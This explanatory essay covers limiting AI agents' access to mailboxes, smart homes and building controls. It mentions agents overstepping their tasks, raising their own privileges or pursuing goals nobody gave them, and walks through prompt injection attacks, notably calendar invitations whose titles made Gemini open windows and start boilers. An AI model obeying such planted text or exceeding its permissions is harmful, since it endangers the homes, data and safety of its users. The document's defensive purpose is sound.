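# Restricting AI access to ordinary resources that can cause harm

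## How ordinary resources become dangerous in an AI's hands

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools rather than only producing text. Companies and households now connect agents to email accounts, calendars, heating controls, code repositories and payment accounts. These ordinary resources have legitimate everyday uses and nobody classes them as weapons, but they can still do harm. Restricting AI access to them means deciding which ones an agent can reach and what it can do with each. Most of those decisions fall to the deployer, the organisation or person that puts the system to work.

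Suppose a small company lets an AI agent send email from its office address to confirm appointments, chase unpaid invoices and answer suppliers. With the same permission, the agent could send the payroll file to a stranger, or falsely tell the bookkeeper, from an address she trusts, that a supplier has changed its bank details. The mail server checks whether the account is allowed to send email, but not whether a particular message should be sent.

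### Capability, affordance and permission

The AI system needs a capability, an affordance and a permission to send the fraudulent message, in the terms used by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) in a report on how people might lose control of AI systems. A capability is something the system can do under ideal conditions, when it has the means and somebody has drawn out its best performance. An affordance is a resource or opportunity in its environment through which it can affect the world, such as the email account. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance in a particular way, such as to read mail but not to send it.

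Technical access and permission are easy to confuse, and Stix and colleagues use two examples to separate them. In the first, an AI system can access a social media site and read posts, but has no permission to publish. In the second, it has permission to publish but can't do so until someone connects it to the site. The second case matters in practice because permissions accumulate. If one employee authorises an agent to post but never connects it, and a colleague installs a web browser tool for another job months later, the agent can then publish even though neither of them decided that it should.

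Stix and colleagues focus on access rather than capability because researchers do not yet agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or at what level, whereas a deployer can see and change an agent's access today. Their full framework also covers the setting in which the agent works. Access and capability are still linked, since access partly determines how close a system comes to the limit of its capabilities. The same permissions also allow more when the model is more capable, so if a vendor swaps in a stronger model, the office agent can do more with the mailbox even though its settings have not changed.

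### How an agent comes to have more access than its task needs

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes how an agent usually works. The agent receives a request, often with outside material attached, decides on an action, picks a tool and runs it in a computing environment. The paper defines the agent as A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the language model, T the set of tools, E the environment and P the authority available to the agent. Risk arises when P exceeds the minimum the task requires and the excess authority passes through the tools in T.

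Some of the excess access comes bundled with the tools. Agents often get their tools from a tool server, which is software that offers them a set of actions. They commonly connect to it through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A tool server for email may let an agent search, send, forward and delete messages, so a deployer who wants only search has to switch off the rest.

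An agent can also get dangerous access through ambient authority, which is access that a program has because of where it runs or whose account it uses, whatever its task. One of Goel's examples is an agent that works through a code repository on a machine where someone has stored cloud credentials. The agent can use them to open the company's cloud storage, though nobody meant that to be part of the job. In another, an agent runs under company-wide credentials, and an employee who isn't allowed to open a certain repository asks the agent to fetch its contents.

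Goel also tested a simple agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with five tools and no defences, running it ten times in each of four scenarios. When file tools would have sufficed but a more powerful command tool was available, the agent went beyond the task in 40% of runs. It did so in every run of the two scenarios that exposed secrets, one through the environment and the other through a chain of steps. Goel designed the scenarios to bring out the problem, and his measure counts any step outside the task, including harmless ones. The test is good evidence that agents use excess access when it is available, but not a reliable estimate of how often this happens in a working office.

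In the remaining scenario, files in the repository contained planted instructions, and the agent strayed in 90% of runs. This is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material that an AI reads and the AI wrongly treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the system can still manipulate it by hiding a line in the CV that tells it to ignore its instructions and approve the application.

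David C's title compares prompt injection to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent that attack because a database can keep commands and data strictly separate. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, including both the employer's instructions and the candidate's CV. David C concludes that it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection completely.

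### Four routes to harm

Some resources act on the physical world directly, so they can cause harm without anyone having to believe or approve anything. Operational technology refers to the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as heating, ventilation, doors, pumps and alarms. A command that turns the heating down overnight saves money in an empty office but endangers a frail person asleep in a cold house.

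Messages, posts and calendar entries can do harm by changing what people believe and do. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) describes a case from Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election. During the pre-election silence, when parties may not campaign in the media, an AI-generated recording appeared online in which a candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. He denied it, the clip spread widely, and he lost. Whether the clip decided the result is still disputed, and no AI agent took part. But the clip was posted through an ordinary channel, and people readily let agents post to such channels.

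A third danger is that some access can be used to gain more. Stix and colleagues note that a system able to create cloud accounts and manage credentials could assign itself computing resources or raise its own privileges. The office mailbox can be used this way too, since many services send password-reset links by email. An agent that can read the mailbox may be able to enter accounts that are not on its list of tools.

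Finally, a resource that is harmless alone may cause harm when combined with another. For example, an agent that can both read the payroll folder and send email could leak payroll data.

A mailbox gives an AI three of these routes to harm, or all four if the building accepts commands by email. A reviewer who asks only whether a tool can directly injure someone will approve the mailbox without comment.

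### Four sources of harm

The source of a harm is separate from the route it takes. The fraudulent message to the bookkeeper, for example, could have four sources. A malicious user might have asked the agent to send it. An outsider might have hijacked the agent with an injected instruction, against its user's wishes. The agent might have made a mistake, such as copying bank details from the wrong document. Or it might have chosen to send the message in pursuit of a goal that nobody gave it.

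Published classifications of these risks differ. Boulanin and colleagues distinguish misuse, accident and structural risk, the last being the unintended effects of AI on society at large. Their category of misuse covers both malicious users and hijackers. Stix and colleagues largely set misuse aside and divide malfunctions into misalignment, where a system's goals depart from what people intended, and "pure malfunction", where the system simply fails. As an example of pure malfunction, they cite early GPT models, which answered a question about one very rare string of characters by explaining the word "distribute". Goel assumes that agents are "benign but fallible", which rules out the agent's own choice as a source of danger.

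A deployer who relies on any one of these works will therefore plan for some of the sources and overlook others. The sources are also hard to tell apart afterwards, because in all four cases the mail log shows an authorised account sending a message. They still need different remedies, since checking who the users are does not stop an injected instruction and filtering incoming mail does not stop a dishonest employee. Withholding a permission that the task does not need works against all four, because it does not depend on anyone's intentions.

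### Least privilege and the confused deputy

That last measure is known in computer security as the principle of least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) says that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed for the job. Saltzer and Schroeder valued the principle chiefly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens the investigation when someone misuses a privilege, since fewer programs have that privilege.

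The core advice for agents is the same. In its May 2026 summary of guidance written with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) tells organisations to introduce agents in stages, keep them to low-risk tasks and enforce strict privilege controls. Low-risk tasks still need privilege controls, because an agent that summarises the morning's mail may do so through an account that can also send, forward and delete messages.

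Least privilege has a known gap. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), the standard account of it, tells what Hardy calls a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the staff let it write to any file in SYSX, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the output file. Because the compiler had permission to write to the directory, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

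The user had no authority over that file but benefited from the compiler's authority, which it held for a different purpose. Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not mark which one it was using for which file. A confused deputy is a program whose legitimate authority someone else uses for their own ends.

Hardy considers whether the compiler could have checked the file name. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, so banning those would have blocked legitimate work. Banning only the billing file would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and someone would have had to revise the compiler whenever SYSX gained a new sensitive file. He adds that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone added the licence. An agent built only to summarise mail can likewise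 become unsafe when someone lets it send mail.

A stricter application of least privilege would have saved the billing records, because the compiler needed to write to only one file but could write to a whole directory. But Hardy warns that the statistics file needs protection too, and a user could have named that file instead. His solution is a ticket that identifies a file and authorises writing to it. The compiler would hold one ticket for the statistics and receive another from the user for the debugging output, and could not mistake one for the other. Security engineers call such a ticket a "capability", which is unrelated to the sense of the word used above. Hardy's employer had built an operating system on this idea, so he was not a neutral judge of the solution, but his diagnosis of the problem does not depend on the solution.

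Language models make the remedy harder to apply. In the compiler, fixed code would decide which ticket goes with which output, but in an agent the model decides, after reading instructions and outside material as one stream of text. David C calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which anyone whose text reaches the agent can use its tools directly. He endorses a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An agent reading mail from strangers would then have only the tools the company would give a stranger. The office agent could therefore no longer answer customers by itself, and might have to leave drafts for a person to send.

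### Why a list of dangerous systems is not enough

If AI agents are only kept away from a list of dangerous systems, such as weapons and power stations, they can still reach a mailbox, a thermostat or a posting account. Such lists are still useful for some cases. Stix and colleagues, for example, would refuse some deployments outright, including direct control of nuclear weapons. But Boulanin and colleagues observe that many, perhaps most, AI applications with peaceful purposes can also serve harmful ones. In their account, diplomacy has struggled to address this, since talks on autonomous weapons have concentrated on military AI, while the negotiators of the UN's Global Digital Compact largely left out turning civilian AI into a weapon because military uses were outside their scope.

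A longer list of prohibitions can still have gaps. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a system should refuse access by default and grant it only in listed cases. A legitimate user who is refused because someone forgot to list a grant will complain, but if someone forgets to list a prohibition, the system allows the access and quite possibly nobody notices.

Export control, the licensing of sensitive goods and technology that leave a country, has long faced a similar problem. Kolja Brockmann, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains that governments keep lists of military items and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. Exporters need a licence for anything that meets the lists' technical descriptions. Because governments cannot anticipate everything, they add catch-all controls for unlisted software and technology destined for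 nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. The same software may therefore need a licence for one customer but not for another.

Restrictions on ordinary resources also need to focus on what someone will do with a thing rather than on what it is. But the catch-all export rules would not transfer, because they cover a short list of grave end uses that does not include forged payment requests. SIPRI also notes that controls cannot extend to every transfer of widely useful data and models without seriously disrupting trade, and that some exporters do not realise the rules apply to them. An exporter can ask about the end use before the goods leave, and the answer will usually hold for a while. A company that connects an agent to its mailbox to answer customers also knows the end use on the first day,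 but one message from a stranger can change it that afternoon, even though the agent's permissions stay the same.

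## Home heating, windows and lights: the Gemini calendar experiment

In early 2025 three security researchers used a calendar invitation to make an AI assistant open the windows of an apartment. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes 14 attack scenarios against assistants built on Gemini, Google's family of language models. The researchers attacked the Gemini web and mobile applications and Google Assistant, which people use to read email, schedule meetings and control home appliances. They ran the experiments only on their own accounts, so that they put only their own data and homes at risk. In every scenario an outsider causes the harm by hijacking the assistant through prompt injection.

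The paper sorts the attacks into five classes. In short-term context poisoning, the planted text affects only the current conversation, for instance by making the assistant read out abuse or recommend an investment. Long-term memory poisoning changes what the assistant has stored about its user, so the effect carries over into later conversations. Tool misuse makes the component that read the planted text do something harmful, such as delete appointments. In automatic agent invocation, the planted text triggers a different component, which is how the researchers used the calendar to control the windows, the boiler and the lights.

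Automatic app invocation goes further by starting other applications on an Android phone. The researchers made the assistant open a Zoom meeting that streamed video of the user, and web pages that revealed the user's rough location or the titles of meetings. Zoom already had permission to use the camera, so the assistant could use the camera through Zoom. A user who reviewed only the assistant's own tools would have seen that it could open links, but might not have realized that this could give it access to the camera.

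The count of 14 demonstrations is slightly too high. The paper's disinformation example comes from an earlier demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Its phishing example is an inference from the investment attack, and it describes a self-spreading email worm as something attackers could build. The researchers did carry out and film the attacks on home appliances.

### How access to the calendar became access to the house

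In Gemini's assistants, a language model called the orchestrator talks to the user, plans the task and calls on specialised agents for Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Home and other services. Google had built in two barriers. Only the orchestrator could start another agent, and each agent's working text stayed private, so the orchestrator received only the agent's output.

The attacker needed only the victim's email address. The researchers sent a calendar invitation whose title contained instructions to the assistant. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming meetings, the calendar agent fetched the events and returned their titles to the orchestrator, as designed. The orchestrator treated the planted title as an instruction. When the user next thanked the assistant, the orchestrator called the Google Home agent, which opened the windows. The researchers used other titles to start the boiler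 and turn on the lights.

Both of Google's barriers held. The calendar agent never started the home agent and never revealed its private working text. The harmful instruction was in the calendar agent's output, which the system was designed to pass on.

The calendar agent had no control over the windows, but the orchestrator could reach both the calendar and the house, so anyone who could get it to read their text could try to use everything it had access to. The orchestrator was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, but with access to a house instead of billing records. The owner's decisions to let other people propose meetings, let the assistant read the calendar, and let it run the appliances were each sensible, but together they gave a stranger a way to open the windows.

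Google lets users choose whether their calendar shows invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only once they have responded by email. Nassi and colleagues expect most users to keep the default. They add that Google warns users that the known-senders setting may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, which could discourage people from choosing it. Even that setting would not block invitations from a spouse, a boss or a former friend, all of whom appear in the paper as possible attackers.

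### Scoring the windows and the boiler

To compare the threats, the researchers adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. They rated each threat's impact and likelihood and combined the two ratings in a matrix.

Impact is the worst rating across four factors: financial, operational, safety and privacy. Each factor is rated negligible, minor, moderate, severe or critical. For example, a financial loss below $100 is minor, and one above $10,000 is critical. For safety, activating a boiler is moderate, and opening a window is severe because a burglar could climb in. Safety impact is critical if the outcome could kill someone, such as when a moving car is hijacked.

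Likelihood is the mean of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. The factors are the equipment an attacker needs, the expertise required, how often the opportunity arises, how much the attacker must know in advance, how long the preparation takes and how much the victim has to do. A mean of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely", 1.8 to 2.4 as "likely", 1.2 to 1.8 as "moderately likely", 0.6 to 1.2 as "unlikely" and anything lower as "very unlikely".

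The window and boiler attacks differ only in what the invitation asks for, so they share one likelihood. By the paper's definitions, a laptop scores 3 for equipment and a computing graduate's skill scores 2 for expertise. The attacker can strike at any time (3), has to know the victim's email address (2) and needs less than a day to prepare (3). The attack depends on something users do routinely, which is to ask about their meetings (2). The likelihood is therefore

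L = (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 15 / 6 = 2.5,

or "very likely". The impacts differ.

| Factor | Opening the windows | Starting the boiler |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | Negligible | Minor |
| Operational | Minor | Minor |
| Safety | Severe | Moderate |
| Privacy | Critical | Negligible |
| Impact (worst of the four) | Critical | Moderate |
| Likelihood | Very likely (2.5) | Very likely (2.5) |
| Risk | Critical | High |

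In the "very likely" row of the matrix, a moderate impact gives a high risk, a severe impact a very high risk and a critical impact a critical risk. The boiler is therefore rated high risk and the windows critical.

The windows are rated a critical risk because of privacy, not burglary. The researchers reasoned that someone could photograph the resident through the open window. They rated the safety factor only severe, which on its own would have produced a very high risk. The critical privacy rating is a stretch, because their own scale reserves it for losses such as stolen emails or a live recording of the user. With an open window, someone would still have to stand outside with a camera, and could often take the same picture through closed glass.

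The boiler rating has the opposite weakness, because it is moderate whoever is at home and however long the boiler runs. Switching the lights gets the same rating. The extra heating cost counts as minor on the financial scale because an absent owner might take hours or days to notice. But the Google Home agent also controls thermostats, and an attacker who turned off a frail person's heating in a freezing week could put their life at risk. Under the same definitions, the impact would be critical and, with the same likelihood, so would the risk. The researchers did not try this case. Their scores describe a typical private user, so a household with a baby or an ill resident would have to rescore its own heating.

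All of these scores are the researchers' judgements. "Likelihood" in this method means how little effort an attack takes, rather than how often it succeeds or how many people attempt it. The result is also close to a boundary, since one point less on any of the six factors would lower the mean to 2.33, or "likely". The windows would then drop to a very high risk, and the boiler would stay at high.

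The paper's headline figure is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but it lists four critical, two very high and four high threats out of 14, which is 71%. Counting the Zoom attack twice, because the researchers delivered it by both calendar and email, would give 11 of 15, or 73%, but the paper does not say they did this. The paper also rates the risk from disinformation as low, although its matrix gives medium for a very likely attack with minor impact. Neither slip affects the window or boiler results, but the percentage looks more exact than the judgements it is based on.

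### Google's fixes and the lower risk scores

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop and deploy its defences. In its reply, which the paper prints, Google thanked them for helping it to "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack". It also called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks in their own homes.

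Google describes three main changes. It extended user confirmations, so a person must explicitly approve risky operations that involve Workspace data (such as mail, calendars and documents), span more than one application, or control a device. It improved its detection of suspicious links. It also added a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to filter out malicious instructions before they influence the assistant.

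The confirmation narrows access the most, because the assistant can propose opening a window but cannot open one unless the user agrees. This can work even if the language model follows a planted instruction, provided that separate software enforces the confirmation and the user reads it before tapping yes. The classifier has to detect each attack, and David C doubts that anyone can fully prevent prompt injection.

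The paper's abstract announces that the risk falls to between very low and medium "in response to deployed mitigations". A reader could easily take this to mean that the researchers attacked Gemini again after Google's fixes and found it safer. In fact the lower scores are a judgement about five guardrails that the researchers themselves propose:

- strict separation between the working text of different agents
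- fixed rules that check what goes into and comes out of each agent
- a comparison of what the assistant would do with and without the outside data
- a block on launching agents, or a confirmation from the user, once outside data is involved
- a limit on how many agents or tools the assistant can use in one go.

The researchers reasoned that an attacker would need advanced AI expertise, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the guardrails and several months of work to get past all five. They therefore lowered the scores for equipment and expertise to 1 and those for knowledge and preparation time to 0. Opportunity stayed at 3 and user interaction at 2, which gives a likelihood of 7/6, or about 1.17, narrowly within the "unlikely" range. The impacts stay the same, so the risk falls from critical to medium for the windows and from high to low for the boiler. One more point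 on any factor would make the attack "moderately likely", and the windows would still be a high risk.

Google reports that it tested its fixes internally by rerunning the original prompts and scenarios with numerous variations, and confirmed that the defences were robust. But it gives no figures, and it was checking its own product. The evidence that the original attacks worked is therefore stronger than the evidence of how much risk remained after the fixes.

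The proposed block on launching agents would most directly address the path from calendar to house, because an assistant that had just read a stranger's text could not then start the home agent. David C endorses a similar rule. The block would make the assistant less convenient, since someone who asks it to check tomorrow's first meeting and set the heating to match would have to confirm the second step or ask for it separately.

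Nassi and colleagues also advise users to switch off every agent they do not need, which applies least privilege at home. They leave both this advice and a countdown with a cancel button out of their revised scores, because most users are not security experts and may not understand the permissions they grant. But some of the guardrails they do count ask the user to confirm an action, so the revised scores still depend partly on users paying attention.

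### Google Home's rules for outside agents

Google's changes applied to its own assistants, but in September 2026 it began opening Google Home to agents from other companies through a tool server called Home MCP. Early access covers subscribers to a $20-a-month plan in the United States, according to *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026). Any agent that supports MCP can connect, including Anthropic's Claude. A connected agent can control devices, read their history, retrieve camera clips and play spoken messages through the home's speakers.

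In developer documentation quoted by Constantin, Google warns that connecting an agent "can result in unexpected or even undesired behaviour". Google also blocks these agents from unlocking doors, reportedly regardless of what else the owner has permitted. Digital Trends also describes this limit in *Your Google Home can now take orders from Claude*.

Like any withheld permission, a flat ban of this kind works against all four sources of harm. Unlike a confirmation, it does not require the owner to be awake to reject a request at three in the morning.

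But the ban covers one action on one kind of device, and a burglar can also get in through an open window. The page for a Google Home plugin for the automation software Node-RED lists "window" as its own device type, and lists opening and closing separately from locking and unlocking. If Google's ban stops at door locks, an agent could still open a ground-floor window. Google's platform supports more than 80 device types, according to its *Ways to build*. Someone who writes rules by type has to consider all of them, plus any new type that is added.

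Google's earlier *Policy changes and certification requirement updates for Smart Home Actions* sets a broader rule. Developers must verify the user a second time before any action that can leave a device "in an unprotected state". The policy's example is unlocking a door, but because the rule is based on an action's effect, it could also cover opening a window or shutter, or disarming an alarm. It is weaker than a ban, because it only requires a second check and lets developers offer users a way to opt out. Someone also has to decide which states count as unprotected, and two developers may disagree about a second-floor window.

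Neither kind of rule works for heating. A rule about entry wouldn't cover a thermostat, because a thermostat doesn't open a way into the house. A ban on thermostats would remove one of the main reasons to connect an agent. Whether a command is dangerous depends on the temperature it sets, the weather and who is indoors, none of which can be determined from the device type. A limit on the setting would work better. For instance, an owner could let the agent choose any temperature between 17 and 22 degrees and enforce that range in the thermostat, where the agent cannot change it. Operators of control systems in commercial buildings also have to set such limits, and more people depend on them.

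A device type can also be too vague to be useful. Google says its Gemini app can control outlets and switches, as well as heaters, curtains and shutters. An outlet may power a lamp, a portable heater or medical equipment. The command to switch it off is the same in each case, so only someone who knows the home can tell which outlet the agent should leave alone.

Restrictions on commands also don't cover the harm that an agent can do by reading data. The device history can show when a family usually leaves and when the children come home. An agent that never touches a lock could pass this on to a burglar, who would then know when to break in. The devices are also computers, and *Hackers' new weapon could soon hide in your smart home* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports Anthropic's October 2026 warning that AI models may soon be able to spread themselves through smart home devices.

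The owner can close some of these gaps. Google's *Data security and privacy on linked third-party app* classifies locks as sensitive devices because they can give physical access to the home. Ordinary outside apps linked to Google Home must pass a certification before they can request access to locks. The certification covers how securely an app handles data, so a certified app could still obey an instruction hidden in an invitation.

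The owner's settings are more precise. Google's *Manage third-party app control of smart home devices* explains that users can turn off an app's access to a type of sensitive device, or to single devices within that type. Choosing by device suits the problem better, since an owner can give an app access to the lock on a garden shed but not the one on the front door.

Those switches are for linked apps and may not cover outside agents. Engadget's *Google Home is going agentic via integration with the MCP standard* quotes Google as saying that agents can work with "all of the devices and event history" in a home. *Model Context Protocol*, from the rival smart-home system Home Assistant, describes a narrower arrangement in which a connected AI app can use the tools the owner allows, and some groups of tools work only for administrators.

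Access to devices added later also needs a decision. When a user turns off even one sensitive device for a linked app, Google stops automatically adding future devices of that type to the app. By contrast, Gemini's own connection covers every device the user's account can access, including those added later. Someone who connects Gemini in June, when their only smart devices are lamps, and buys a smart heater in November gives the assistant control of the heater without deciding to.

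## Building and plant control: the rules for operational technology

Office blocks, hospitals and warehouses usually control their heating through a building management system, a network of sensors, controllers and computers that also runs the cooling, ventilation and lighting, and often the door locks and alarms. Staff adjust its many settings on a screen. An AI agent connected to the system can change the same settings, and the screen may not show which of them could hurt someone.

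An agent told to save energy might lower a hospital's hot water tank from 60 to 40 degrees. The taps would still run warm, but Legionella bacteria, which cause a severe pneumonia, multiply at that temperature. In a cold store, a rise of a few degrees overnight can spoil vaccines without changing how they look. Switching off the fans at six in the evening is sensible in a meeting room but dangerous in an underground car park, where exhaust fumes collect. A door schedule with the wrong holiday in it can leave a pharmacy store unlocked for a weekend. If an agent raises the cold store's alarm threshold from 8 to 15 degrees because staff complain about false alarms, they may not learn of the next compressor failure until the stock is ruined.

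People have less time to notice a problem in a data centre. Suppose a server room holds 500 cubic metres of air and its equipment gives off 200 kilowatts of heat, which is 200 kilojoules every second. Warming a cubic metre of air by one degree takes about 1.2 kilojoules, so warming all the air in the room by one degree takes about 600 kilojoules. If an agent switches off the cooling, the air warms by a third of a degree every second, or 20 degrees in a minute. A real room warms more slowly because walls and metal racks absorb much of the heat, but the staff may still have only minutes before the servers shut down to prevent damage.

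The agent that cools the hospital's water makes a mistake because it overlooks the bacteria. An outsider could get the same result on purpose by planting an instruction in a maintenance report that the agent reads.

### Two break-ins that involved no AI

In 2021 an engineering firm lost control of the automation system in a German building. Attackers had wiped the devices and locked them with a security key that is part of KNX, a building control technology widely used in Europe. The firm called in Limes Security, which recovered the key so that the firm could reprogram the devices and restore the lighting, window shutters and motion detectors, according to Dark Reading's *Lights Out*. Limes later heard of similar attacks, including one that locked another European engineering firm out of a KNX system.

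The manufacturer ABB, in *Setting the BCU key by a Cyber Attack*, tells customers that they can avoid such attacks "very easily" by never leaving an installation directly reachable from the internet. ABB has an interest in blaming the connection rather than the product, but the people who dealt with the German case gave the same advice. Eberstaller, in *House of Br1cks*, explains that owners leave installations exposed because electricians set these systems up and may not see a remedy that is obvious to IT staff.

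The attackers did their damage with functions meant for engineers, who need to program devices and protect them with a key. An agent that adjusts temperatures needs permission to operate the system but not to program it. If a contractor connects the agent through an engineering account because one is already available, anyone who hijacks the agent may be able to lock the owner out of the building's controls. This is another case of ambient authority, and the remedy is a separate account that can change only a few settings.

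In the other case, thieves entered the computer network of Target, an American retailer, in November and December 2013 and stole the financial and personal information of as many as 110 million customers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). They probably got in with credentials stolen from a heating and air-conditioning contractor, although some of the information behind the committee's account was unconfirmed, as the law firm Wiggin and Dana notes in *Kill Chain Analysis of Target Data Breach Is a Chilling Read*.

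The thieves appear to have entered Target's network through a contractor's business account, not through the air conditioning controls. The contractor, Fazio Mechanical Services, denied that it monitored or controlled any heating, cooling or refrigeration for Target. In its *Statement on Target data breach by HVAC vendor Fazio Mechanical Services* (2014), which a writer called Dissent posted on DataBreaches.net, it said its connection served only electronic billing, contract submission and project management. Fazio was defending itself, but the Senate staff also described the account as one for invoices and contracts.

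An account for paperwork apparently gave outsiders their first access to a network, and from there they reached customers' data. In the German case, the outsiders damaged the building's controls directly. A deployer who connects an agent to a building therefore has to check which controls the agent can change and which other systems somebody could reach from the agent's account.

### The December 2025 principles

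The fullest official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The advice is voluntary and is written for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. But its definition of operational technology includes building management systems, fire control systems and physical access controls, so the owner of an ordinary office can apply most of it to the same equipment.

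The guidance has four principles. The first is to understand AI, including its particular risks and the skills that staff may lose by relying on it. The second is to consider whether AI suits the job at all. CISA tells operators to check whether an established technology would do before they choose a newer, more complex one. The third is to set up governance and assurance by naming who is responsible for what and testing the system away from live equipment first. The fourth is to build in oversight and failsafe practices.

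CISA and its partners use the Purdue model, a standard way of arranging industrial equipment and networks in layers, to describe where AI usually works. The building examples in the table are illustrations.

| Level | Example in a building | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Temperature sensors, valves, fans | Supplying data to train models |
| 1: local controllers | The controller of one boiler | Small models that spot anomalies or hold a known safe state |
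| 2: local supervision | The operator's screen for a plant room | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Records and oversight for the whole site | Predicting maintenance, advising operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office email, purchasing, planning | Language models and agents, sometimes working on exported data |

Language models typically belong at the top of the hierarchy, in the business networks. The models lower down are mostly narrower and predict a quantity or classify a reading. An office agent that can also write settings to a boiler's controller has access from the top of the hierarchy almost to the bottom.

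The agencies write that systems such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, because AI may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. Some safety decisions are hard to recognize. Deciding when to evacuate a building is obviously one, but the person who asked an agent to cut the hospital's energy bill thought of the tank temperature as a question of cost. To follow the agencies' advice, an operator has to review the settings beforehand and mark the ones that can injure someone, since the agent's instructions won't identify them.

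The advice on data flow holds even if operators sort the decisions wrongly. They should push data out of the control network to the AI and give the AI no lasting access back in. Where data has to cross into the business network, CISA recommends one-way transfer and an audited staging area. With this setup, an agent can read that the cold store is warming and tell the engineer, but it cannot control the cold store, even if an outsider hijacks the agent.

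A hijacked or mistaken agent can still give the engineer bad advice, so CISA suggests training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or what they can see and hear. The exported data can also help an attacker. CISA lists network diagrams and equipment inventories among the records that need protection, and warns that readings such as temperature and voltage can reveal an organisation's activities.

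Where an AI does control equipment, the agencies want a person involved in important decisions. They tell operators to be careful with active control in general and to limit it when there is no human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. In the server room example, requiring a person to approve changes to the cooling can prevent the accident. If that person only monitors a dashboard, they have to be at their desk when the problem appears and have only a few minutes to understand and reverse it.

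Operators should decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before they switch back to conventional automation or manual control, and plan how to bypass it. That plan depends on people who still know how to run the plant by hand, which is one reason CISA is concerned about lost skills. CISA also asks for logs that identify the AI separately from any ordinary user or machine. Investigators could then tell that the agent changed the tank temperature, though they would still have to work out whether it made a mistake or had been hijacked.

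Some control devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. CISA advises buyers to require details of these features in the contract, ask whether the product can run without constant access to the supplier's cloud, and keep the ability to turn the AI off. Without these steps, a building owner who replaces a worn-out controller may end up giving an AI access to the plant.

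*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) is the full version of the May 2026 guidance that recommends keeping agents to low-risk tasks. It covers ordinary IT environments and refers readers to the December 2025 principles for governance in operational technology. In one of its examples, an agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. In a building, an agent told to minimise energy use might likewise turn off the car park fans. In both cases, the harm comes from how the agent chooses to reach the goal it was given.

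The newer guide also says that an agent should by default stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. That works for paperwork, because an unpaid invoice can wait until morning. But an agent that stops halfway through a task in a plant room may leave a heater running. Stopping is safe there only if something else takes over the heater, so the earlier advice about falling back to conventional automation matters more.

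### Limits that an agent cannot change

A conventional controller is still software, so someone with enough access can change its settings, whereas a mechanical thermostat cut-out has no settings on the network. In a common design, a strip made of two metals bends as it warms and, at a fixed temperature, pushes open a switch in the heater's power supply. The cut-out responds only to heat, so it works regardless of where a command came from, even if the deployer set the agent's permissions incorrectly.

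The hospital's tank needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. Suppose an independent thermostat turns the heater on whenever the water falls below a minimum temperature, T_min, and a cut-out turns it off at a maximum, T_max. If C means that the building management system is calling for heat, then

heater on = (C or T < T_min) and T < T_max.

Whatever the value of C, the heater runs when the tank is below the minimum and stays off when it is at or above the maximum. The agent's command has an effect only between the two limits. If the minimum is 60 degrees and an agent trying to save energy repeatedly asks for 40, the heater will still keep the tank at about 60.

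This holds only if the agent has no other way to defeat the limits. If it can switch off the circuit that supplies the heater, the water will cool whatever the lower thermostat does. The upper limit still holds in a power cut, because a heater without power cannot overheat the water. An engineer therefore has to identify what each limit depends on and block the agent's access to that too. Cut-outs also wear out, so somebody has to test them.

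Some equipment has no single safe position to fall back on. A door that unlocks when the power fails lets people escape from a fire, but it also lets a thief into the pharmacy store. Turning off a heater prevents overheating but, as in the home, can leave the building dangerously cold. The designer must decide which danger matters more for each door and heater. For a fire exit, escape should come first, and the pharmacy store can have its own lock that no agent controls.

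### The EU's category for critical infrastructure

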